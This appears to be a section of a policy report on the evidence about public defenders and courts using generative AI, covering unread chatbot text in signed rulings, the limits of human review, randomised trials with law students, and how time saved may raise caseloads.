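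Translation can create problems and also hide them. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish speaker for permission to search his car. The software's Spanish could mean "Can I find the car?", and a federal judge excluded the drugs found in the search because the driver had not clearly consented. A tool that translated the recording back into English might well produce "Can I search the car?" followed by "Yes", which would hide the mistranslation that the defence argument depends on. When consent or a confession matters, the defender needs the original audio and a qualified interpreter.

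### Signed but unread rulings

Chilean court rulings provide some of the clearest evidence that people sign AI text without reading it properly. In *Aquí tienes la parte considerativa y resolutiva*, an investigation for the outlet CIPER, Miranda Lozano (2026) searched the judiciary's public databases for phrases typical of chatbots, such as "Claro, aquí tienes" ("Sure, here you have"). At least nine rulings contained text copied directly from a chatbot's reply. They came from civil, criminal, labour and family courts and from courts of appeal.

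In Puente Alto, a bank wanted to seize a debtor's belongings over a student loan debt of more than 11.7 million pesos. The ruling that rejected the debtor's defence included the words "Perfecto. Con base en tu instrucción específica" ("Perfect. Based on your specific instruction"), followed by an offer to provide the reasoning and the decision. Ricardo Lillo, a legal scholar at Adolfo Ibáñez University, told CIPER that the court had delegated a judgement that nobody should delegate. In Iquique, a criminal court's ruling acquitting a defendant of violent robbery contained a similar phrase in its assessment of the security-camera footage.

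On 6 October, the Santiago Court of Appeal signed a ruling that included the instructions to the chatbot. The case concerned a debt of about $54,600. La Prensa Austral's *Escándalo en tribunales* (2026) quotes the prompt, which told the model to act as an appeal judge and write the reasoning for "[rechazando/acogiendo]" ("rejecting/upholding") the appeal. Someone had left both options in the template.

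The leftover text shows that nobody read those passages carefully before signing. It doesn't prove that the decisions were wrong, or that the judges used the chatbot before making up their minds. The count of nine rulings is a minimum, because CIPER's search could find only those in which someone forgot to delete the chatbot's introduction, and a person can delete that without reading the rest.

Having several judges sign a decision does not always prevent errors. Crónica Viva's *Sala Superior anula condena porque juez de primera instancia usó IA* (2026) reports that an appeal court in Peru annulled a 14-year sentence that a panel of judges had imposed for sexual touching. In rejecting the defence's arguments, the panel had cited up to seven rulings that did not exist or had nothing to do with the case. The defence raised the problem on appeal. Cuarto Poder's *Los jueces y la IA* notes that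 decisions in Colombia and India have also been overturned because of non-existent citations.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks the problem lies in the rules as well as the reviewers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The evidence suggested that people could not do what the policies required. They followed bad advice and overrode good advice. Green therefore argued that the policies do harm by making flawed tools seem acceptable. An agency can buy a poor system, point to the human reviewer as the safeguard, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

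The Santiago ruling fits this pattern. According to Cooperativa's *Eres un juez* (2026), the court's president asked for an immediate explanation from the substitute court lawyer who had handled the case. That lawyer may well have made the mistake, but the judges had signed the ruling.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. By this standard, a defender's office would have to show that its lawyers catch a drafting tool's errors before it could adopt the tool, and a policy that a lawyer will check everything would not be enough.

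Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, found that the New York courts' rules on AI rely on training, checklists and human review, but that there is little evidence on how often legal AI tools fail, how serious the failures are, or how easily a reviewer can detect them. Without that evidence, a lawyer cannot know how much checking is enough.

One reply to Green is that oversight works under certain conditions, so the task is to create them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats oversight as a way to reduce risk and examines when it succeeds. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. A defender can reject a draft and usually wants to protect the client. But the relevant knowledge is harder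 to get when the evidence is 200 hours of video, and self-control is harder to maintain at the end of a long day.

Green's evidence also applies less directly to drafting tools than to the risk scores used in bail decisions. A defender can check a draft against the cases it cites, but a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. The debt experiment shows that reviewers with access to the source can improve on the AI's work, since students with AI scored higher than the AI alone on most requirements. Green's criticism is strongest for summaries of recordings, because checking them fully would take as long as watching all the recordings.

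Review by a lawyer is still justified despite this criticism, because the client is entitled to a lawyer who takes responsibility for the work. But a rule requiring review is a poor reason to buy a tool whose output reviewers cannot realistically check.

### Remedies for weak review

A lawyer who reads the main documents before opening the AI's version has something to compare it with. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel advises judges to review the record and work through the hard questions first, because an early AI answer can start to shape the analysis. A list of issues like the one drawn up before reading the Bellevue motion serves the same purpose for defenders, but it won't help if they later let the tool replace their own reasoning. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study in which about 100 law students all used AI to revise a memo at the end.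 Weaker drafts often improved, but some stronger ones got worse.

Checking a sample of the sources takes less time than checking them all, but it does little to protect an individual client. If one of 20 claims is wrong and the lawyer checks five at random, the chance of finding the error is 25%. The lawyer would do better to check the five claims on which the motion depends. Random checks are more useful for a supervisor who wants to estimate the error rate across many drafts.

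A supervisor can estimate what share of errors a reviewer catches by planting some. Suppose a supervisor puts ten false statements into drafts based on closed cases, and a lawyer finds eight. The estimated catch rate is 80%, but with only ten errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Fifty planted errors, with 40 found, would narrow the range to about 66% to 90%. If the lawyer also found four genuine errors, the 80% estimate suggests there were five in total and one remains. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

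An office can test its reviewers by planting errors in AI drafts from closed cases, much as airport security services project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. There seems to be no published trial of this method in a law office. Closed cases are safer because a planted error in a live motion might reach the judge. The results could help an office show whether its reviewers rely too much on AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a single decision will rarely prove such a bias and that many observations are usually needed.

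A second reader can help a great deal if they check the draft independently. In a draft with 20 claims and a 5% error rate, one reader who catches 80% of errors leaves an 18% chance that at least one error survives. A second, independent reader who also catches 80% reduces that chance to about 4%. If the second reader trusts the first and catches only 20% of the remaining errors, the chance is still about 15%. The second reader should therefore work from the sources, without seeing the first reader's marks.

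Software can also act as a second reader. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from briefs into which they had inserted citation errors. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55.0%. If both figures come from the same counts, only about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a defender would have to look into roughly six false alarms for every four real errors. Newer models would probably do better, but all five struggled with subtle errors, which lawyers also tend to miss.

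Training can steer people towards AI output that is easier to check. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to three groups. One group received an AI assistant and training on how to use it, another received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Judges trained to use the assistant used it about four times as much as those given the assistant with general training. They also shifted towards using it to improve and summarise text, and asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to verify. The experiment did not test whether they caught more errors in its output.

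All of these remedies take time. Los Angeles court lawyers spend about four minutes on each default judgment, or less than 20 seconds per requirement. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests that the court had granted and found six with defects that should have prevented judgment, so reviewers can miss serious errors even when no AI is involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that human approval of each decision turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises, and recommends reserving the closest control for high-stakes decisions.

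Checking a defender's motion with 20 claims takes three hours and 20 minutes at ten minutes per claim. An office that requires this check has to count those hours when it assigns cases. If managers instead use the time saved on drafting to take more clients, lawyers will cut back on review first.

### Junior lawyers and the skill to review

Lawyers have traditionally learned the skills needed to review drafts by writing drafts themselves. A new defender who watches dozens of body-camera recordings learns that a pause before a search may matter, or that two officers' accounts may match too neatly. If software always picks out the important passages, that lawyer may never learn to notice what it leaves out. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that habitually delegating routine tasks erodes legal reasoning, which lawyers need to review drafts well.

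Law firm leaders share this concern. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* reports on interviews with 16 of them in six countries, in which junior lawyers who use AI for routine work were a particular worry. These are managers' impressions from commercial firms, and nobody tested the junior lawyers.

The Minnesota experiment suggests the opposite, at least in the short term. Students who had used AI to bring together legal materials did better on that task and on the next analysis, which everyone had to write without AI. The tool may have given them a better understanding of the law to build on. But the experiment covered a short series of tasks, and a lawyer's skills develop or fade over years.

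There is no comparable long-term evidence from law, but a study of doctors is less reassuring. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. It also concerns experienced doctors losing a skill, whereas a new defender may never acquire the equivalent legal skill.

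Offices can reduce the risk without keeping new lawyers away from AI. A junior defender could watch all the footage in a few early cases, write a chronology and only then compare it with the software's version. The lawyer would learn from the differences what the software tends to miss, and a supervisor would see the lawyer's own common oversights. Experienced defenders could do the same with one case every few months.

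## Whether reviewed AI work is better or only faster

In experiments, law students have usually finished legal tasks sooner with AI, and with newer tools they have often earned higher grades. There is hardly any evidence on whether AI helps a public defender's clients.

### What "better" can mean

A claim that AI improves legal work may refer to the time a lawyer saves, the grade an expert gives the document, the errors left in the final version, or the client's result, such as a dismissal, a better plea offer, a shorter sentence or less time in custody. One of these can easily improve without the others. Suppose a defender uses AI to write a motion for a client's release in one hour instead of four. If the hearing is on Thursday either way, the client gains nothing from the faster drafting. If the earlier filing moves the hearing to Tuesday and the judge grants release, the client spends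 two fewer days in jail, even if the motion is no better than one written without AI.

*How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an article in Insurance Thought Leadership by one of the researchers behind the main trials, argues that the important question is whether lawyers using AI outperform comparable lawyers who do not. That is the right question for an office deciding whether to buy a tool, but this comparison tests the tool and the lawyer's review together. Measuring the review's contribution separately requires comparing reviewed and unreviewed output from the same tool.

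### The GPT-4 experiment

*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 helped students with simple multiple-choice questions on law school exams but not with complex essays. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) then reported the first randomised trial of language models in legal work, which dates from the summer of 2023 and used tasks that a junior lawyer might do.

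Fifty-nine University of Minnesota law students each completed four tasks, two with GPT-4 and two without. They wrote a house-painting contract, a section of an employee handbook, a memo advising a company whether to put an allergen warning on a product, and a federal complaint that included a malicious prosecution claim. The professors who ran the study graded the work on a four-point scale.

| Task | Grade without GPT-4 | Grade with GPT-4 | Minutes without | Minutes with |
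|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 |
| Handbook section | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 |

GPT-4 reduced the time spent on all four tasks by a statistically significant amount, but quality rose significantly only for the contract. The memo is the closest of the four to a defence motion, because the students had to read several cases and apply them to a set of facts. It took 12% less time with GPT-4, the smallest percentage saving, and its average grade fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance.

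The students were supposed to review what GPT-4 wrote. They had watched about two hours of training videos, which taught them to assess each assignment themselves first and not to rely mechanically on the output. They timed their own work, including any checking they did, but the researchers did not measure the checking separately. The graders did not know who had written each document or whether the student had used AI. One professor graded all the answers to a given task, which kept the standard consistent but provided no second opinion.

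The time savings also don't account for a supervisor's check, because students were told to stop once they would feel comfortable giving the work to a supervising lawyer. A defender who signs a motion usually has no supervisor to do that check.

GPT-4 improved grades on two tasks, the complaint and the contract, where weaker students gained the most. Strong students gained little in quality but saved about as much time as everyone else. If the same holds for defenders, an office's newest lawyers would improve their documents the most.

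### A reasoning model and a retrieval tool

GPT-4 is now several generations old. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two later designs. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Vincent AI is a legal research product that uses RAG to draw on a collection of legal sources. The trial ran in October and early November 2024 (AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*), so these tools are no longer current either.

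LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports the results of a study in which 127 students from the Minnesota and Michigan law schools completed six assignments with o1-preview, with Vincent or without AI.

| Measure | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Higher graded quality, in four of six assignments | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Less time to complete, in five of six assignments | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
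| Hallucinations in the completed work | 3 | 11 |

In this study, AI improved quality as well as speed. The gains were mostly in litigation work, which is encouraging for defenders. The one transactional task, a non-disclosure agreement, showed no improvement. Students using o1-preview also produced deeper legal analysis in three of the six assignments.

However, the higher grades came mainly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. The evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, except for o1-preview on an assignment that asked students to analyse a single supplied document. A defender could therefore file a motion that reads much better but is no more likely to be right about the law. Clear writing helps a busy judge, but it may also make a reviewer less suspicious of the draft.

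The hallucinations are the trial's most direct evidence about review, because they survived whatever checking the students did. If all 127 students completed all six assignments, split evenly among the three conditions, each condition produced about 254 documents. At most, about one in 23 documents written with o1-preview contained a hallucination, and about one in 85 written with Vincent. According to the abstract of the 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students using Vincent had roughly as many hallucinations as students working without AI. Restricting the AI's sources seems to have prevented most of the extra hallucinations, but Vincent's three cases are too few for a reliable rate.

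Reports of this trial often quote its productivity gains, which look far larger than the time savings. The 2025 version put them at 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview, while the published abstract gives 50% to 130% across the two tools. The largest time reduction in the trial was 37%, which lets a lawyer do 59% more tasks of the same quality in an hour (1 ÷ 0.63 = 1.59). The higher productivity figures must therefore reflect something besides speed, presumably the better grades, so an office should not use them to estimate hours saved or how many more motions each lawyer could write.

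### AI at the start and end of a task

The Minnesota experiment with AI-revised memos, published in April 2026, also tested AI at an earlier stage. Four professors ran the experiment, using a problem from an obscure area of property law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the procedure. In the half of the work that resembled a defender's, students had up to 75 minutes to explain a legal rule from five supplied sources, and later up to 60 minutes to apply it to a client's facts. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain the rule, the other worked without AI, and neither could use AI to apply the rule.

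Students who used Gemini explained the rule 50% to 70% better and finished faster, according to Minnesota Law. The gain was much larger than in the earlier trials. The task suited AI because the students did not know the subject and the sources were complete, correct and short enough to read in the time allowed. A defender might see a similar benefit when researching a new kind of forensic evidence, but probably not when writing a motion about a car search after having argued fifty of them.

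Some of the better memos got worse in the final revision with Gemini, for which the students had only 20 minutes. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, thinks tiredness and time pressure may have contributed.

Chance could also explain this pattern. A student whose first memo scored unusually high was probably a little lucky, and would tend to score lower the next time with or without AI. Students with unusually low first scores would tend to improve for the same reason. Because nobody revised the memo without Gemini, the trial cannot separate this effect from any harm Gemini did. The earlier GPT-4 experiment dealt with the problem by checking how closely students' grades matched on two tasks done without AI.

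The researchers nevertheless advise lawyers not to use AI when they are mentally tired or under artificially tight deadlines. This advice is sensible but very hard for public defenders to follow. They want AI largely because they are short of time, and they might use it for a motion due the next morning.

### Reviewed and unreviewed output

The debt experiment by Worledge and colleagues comes closest to measuring what human review adds. The researchers compared law students working with and without AI, and also scored the AI's recommendations before anyone had reviewed them. They judged all the answers against labels decided by a majority vote of trained research assistants. The results below are averages of the published scores for the seven legal requirements.

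| Who decided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Students without AI | 88.4% |
| AI without review | 92.7% |
| Students reviewing AI | 93.7% |

Adding a human reviewer to the AI raised accuracy by about one percentage point, a difference that was not statistically significant. Review lowered accuracy from 93% to 91% on one requirement, whether the creditor asked for more than its original claim allowed.

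The net gain was small partly because students introduced errors as well as correcting them. Since students caught most of the AI's mistakes, fewer than 3.7% of the final answers were uncorrected AI errors. But 6.3% of the final answers were wrong, so students must have introduced new errors in at least 2.6% of them, by overruling a correct recommendation or by running out of time. A reviewer can make a good draft worse, and an office that counts only the errors its lawyers catch will miss the ones they introduce.

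Students reviewing the AI's work were also about 26% faster than students working alone, taking roughly 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. The AI supplied quotations from the file, so checking an answer was often quicker than finding one. They saved the most time when they had to search many pages of evidence for the answer, which resembles a defender's search through discovery.

The improvement over unaided students came mostly from fewer false alarms. On the last payment date and time limit, students without AI wrongly objected to about 42 valid cases, and those with AI to about 23. Fewer false alarms help a court, but a defender cares much more about missed defects, because missing one may lose the client a motion, while a false alarm means some extra reading.

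This evidence does not justify filing unreviewed motions. The experiment used fixed yes-or-no questions, and the evidence was in a file of about 55 pages. Current models do much worse on longer legal assignments. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in an October 2026 test of legal agents. A lawyer might quickly fix many of the rest, but someone has to find the errors first.

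### Evidence from working offices

Experiments with students can't show whether busy lawyers will use a tool, or what for. Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 legal aid workers up to two months' access to paid AI tools. American legal aid organisations mostly handle civil matters such as evictions and benefits, for clients much like a public defender's.

Afterwards, 90% of the participants reported being more productive, and 75% intended to continue using AI. But the study did not time their work against that of colleagues without AI or have independent graders compare the documents. People often misjudge how much time a new tool saves, and when a draft appears in seconds, they can easily forget the time spent checking it.

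The researchers randomised only who received extra support, which included office hours and examples from colleagues. Of the participants who received it, 88% reported positive effects, compared with 62% of those with ordinary access, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*. The support probably helped people find good uses for the tools, though it may also have made them more inclined to answer favourably. Either way, an office that buys licences without paying for training may get less from them.

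The participants limited their risk by using AI for tasks they considered safer, such as document summaries, preliminary research, first drafts and plain-language explanations. Most of these choices make sense for defenders too, but summaries are doubtful because they may leave something out.

Public defender offices have published less evidence on speed or quality. Stammbach and colleagues did not time New Jersey's lawyers or grade their briefs, and the data-entry saving in Los Angeles County was only a supplier's forecast.

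A larger estimate comes from related work in the English and Welsh probation service, where officers use an AI tool called Justice Transcribe to record notes of meetings. The tool, which the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* examines, could save an estimated 450,000 staff hours a year, Scottish Legal News reports. These transcripts are easier to check than most defence work because the officer attended the meeting and remembers what people said, whereas a defender reading a transcript of a police interview was usually not in the room.

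### Results for clients

Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, set out to measure results in public defence. They gave public defenders software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. A defender who knows the likely sentence can give better advice on a plea offer and may negotiate a better one. In tests, the software predicted sentences more accurately than the defenders did.

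The defenders had expressed strong interest in the software but used it so little that the researchers could not tell whether it affected sentences. In interviews, lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the benefits would justify the change. Some distrusted the software because it lacked information they had about the case, even though its predictions were better than theirs. The software made predictions rather than drafts, so the experiment is not evidence against drafting tools, but it shows why enthusiasm in a survey is a poor substitute for records of use.

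Searches of preprints since mid-2025, the wider web, and news coverage of pilots in defender offices found no study that measured clients' outcomes when AI drafted the legal analysis, and no randomised trial of generative AI with practising lawyers. The searches did not cover prosecution offices' own evaluations, so such evaluations may exist.

Such a study would need many cases. Suppose 20% of an office's cases end in dismissal and a tool raises that to 22%, a worthwhile improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the study would need about 6,500 cases with the tool and 6,500 without it. It would need more if the researchers assigned the tool by lawyer instead of by case, because one lawyer's cases tend to have similar results.

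The Los Angeles County office, with more than 100,000 clients a year, could run a trial large enough to detect a difference of 2 percentage points between the groups, but a small county office could not. If lawyers used the tool in only one case in ten, the difference would shrink to 0.2 percentage points, and the trial would need about a hundred times as many cases.

Researchers could get an answer sooner by measuring what happens between the drafting of a document and the verdict, such as how many suppression motions defenders file, how often judges grant them, and how many days clients wait for a bail hearing. These measures are closer to what clients care about than a professor's grade. But a rise in filings would not be a good sign if judges denied most of the additional motions.

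### From law students to public defenders

AI probably saves defenders time, but less than it saved students in the trials. In almost every comparison, people produce legal text faster with AI, and there is no obvious reason why defenders would be an exception. But students in the control groups wrote from scratch, whereas a defender usually starts from an old motion. If adapting a colleague's motion takes 90 minutes, there is much less time for AI to save.

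Without AI, an overloaded defender may file no motion at all. A lawyer with less than an hour for each misdemeanour case cannot spend four on a motion. If AI makes it possible to file a sound motion in two hours, the lawyer spends more time than if they had filed nothing, but the client has a chance to exclude the evidence. None of the trials could measure this benefit, because all of them required every participant to complete the task.

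The quality gains are less certain to carry over to public defence. Experienced defenders resemble the stronger students, who gained little from GPT-4. The trials also gave students most of the facts and often the law, so they did not have to search hours of video or find out that a client's story had changed. No opponent checked their work for mistakes. But defenders know the law and the local courts better than the students did, so they would probably catch some errors that the students missed.

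Civil and criminal work differ most in how much harm an error can do. A clumsy clause in a house-painting contract might lead to a dispute over the job, while an error in a motion to suppress may lead to a conviction. An average grade does not reflect that difference. If AI slightly improves 19 motions and ruins the twentieth, the average may rise even though one client goes to prison.

Newer models weaken only some of these objections. They write better drafts than GPT-4 or o1-preview did, and a 2026 trial might well find larger gains. But a better model does not reduce the time a person needs to read an opinion or listen to a recording.

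### The break-even point

AI saves time on a document only if

generation + review + correction < time by hand

Generating a draft includes choosing the documents to give the tool, writing the request and waiting for a usable result. Correcting it includes finding a replacement for any authority that turns out to be wrong.

Suppose a defender could write a motion to suppress without AI in 240 minutes, close to the 244 minutes that students in the GPT-4 experiment needed for the client memo. The AI draft makes 20 factual and legal claims, and the defender already knows the case file. In a light check, the defender confirms that the cited cases exist and reads the draft once. In a full check, the defender traces every claim to its source. The minutes below are illustrative.

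| Step | Light check | Full check, 10 minutes per claim | Full check, 7.5 minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Review | 40 | 200 | 150 |
| Correction | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 250 | 200 |
| Saved from 240 minutes | 160 | −10 | 40 |

With a light check, using the AI draft saves two-thirds of the time it takes to write the motion by hand. With a full check, it takes slightly longer than writing by hand at ten minutes per claim and breaks even at nine and a half. At seven and a half minutes per claim, the defender saves 40 minutes, or about 17%, which is not far from the 12% that students saved on the client memo.

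The full check saves so little because most of the time spent on a careful motion goes into reading. If the defender spends 150 of the 240 minutes reading cases and evidence and 90 writing, AI can save only part of the 90 minutes, because an honest check of its draft requires most of the same reading. A much larger saving would mean that the defender had read less.

A lawyer can sometimes safely read less when a tool links each claim to the exact passage that supports it. If checking then takes five minutes per claim, the total falls to 150 minutes and the defender saves an hour and a half. The debt experiment suggests that quotations from the file can speed up review, provided the lawyer also reads the text around the linked passage.

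A better model saves little additional time unless the lawyer also checks less. If it halves the time for corrections from 30 minutes to 15, a fully checked draft saves only 15 more minutes, because the 150 or 200 minutes of review stay the same.

Errors that the review misses also take time to correct later. If 5% of the claims are wrong, about 40% of the motions would still contain an error after a light check that catches half of all errors, and about 5% after a full check that catches 95%. The light check takes 170 fewer minutes per motion than the full check. Counting only the lawyer's time, the light check saves time overall unless each flawed motion later takes more than about eight hours to correct (170 ÷ 0.35 = 486 minutes).

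Many errors would take up less of the lawyer's time than that, since the lawyer could file a corrected version in an afternoon and some mistakes would never come to light. An office that counts only its own hours may therefore conclude that light checks are efficient. That calculation leaves out the best argument for a full check, which is that the client may stay in jail because of a mistake.

### Where the saved hours go

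Supporters hope that if AI still saves time after proper review, lawyers will spend that time with clients and on investigation. One defender told Stammbach and Henderson that this is already happening in New Jersey. According to LawNext's *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025), Legal Aid of North Carolina is testing an AI voice agent that handles first contact with clients so that its 200 lawyers can concentrate on work such as court appearances.

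The same organisation also hopes to help more people. Its chief innovation officer, Scheree Gilchrist, called AI "a force multiplier to scale our services". Law360's *Pro Bono Leaders See AI's Potential To Close Justice Gap* reports that leaders of law firm pro bono programmes and legal aid groups expect lawyers to serve more clients with the time they save, though the effect so far is unclear.

In civil legal aid, serving more clients is usually a clear benefit, because many people an organisation turns away will have no lawyer at all. But in public defence, the state must provide a lawyer to everyone who is entitled to one, so if each defender can handle more cases, the state can hire fewer defenders. A county can do this without announcing a higher caseload, by leaving a vacancy unfilled because the remaining lawyers have new software.

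There are exceptions. Where defendants are waiting for a lawyer, as in Oregon, or an office is turning people away, as in Long Beach, a defender who takes five more clients may help five people who would otherwise have no lawyer. A somewhat rushed lawyer is usually better than none. But this supports only emergency use, and a state could make the emergency permanent by treating the larger caseload as normal.

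The time saved is also modest. The national panel of defence lawyers allowed 35 hours for a low-grade felony. If research and drafting take 30% of that and AI cuts them by a quarter, the lawyer saves about 2.6 hours per case. For a lawyer with 59 cases a year, the office can give each client those 2.6 hours or assign about five more clients. For one client, 2.6 hours could be enough for a jail visit and a search for a witness.

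AI may help lawyers in the most overloaded offices use their time better, but no plausible saving would give them enough time for an adequate felony defence. A Missouri lawyer with 350 felonies a year has less than six hours for each, even without holidays. AI would have to cut the work in a low-grade case by 83% to fit it into that time. The largest reduction in the trial of o1-preview and Vincent was 37%. If AI cut every part of the case by that much, including court hearings and talks with the client, the case would still take 22 hours, and a lawyer could handle 94 a year.

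Unless something prevents it, time saved by AI seems more likely to lead to higher caseloads, because new cases keep arriving and a budget saving is easier to see than a longer conversation with a client. A cap on cases offers some protection. Washington State's limit of 47 felony credits a year applies however fast a lawyer can draft, so time saved there should go to existing clients once offices comply. But the limit is based on estimates of hours per case, and a government could argue that AI has made those estimates too high. To answer that argument, defenders would need their own records of time spent on review, client visits and investigation.
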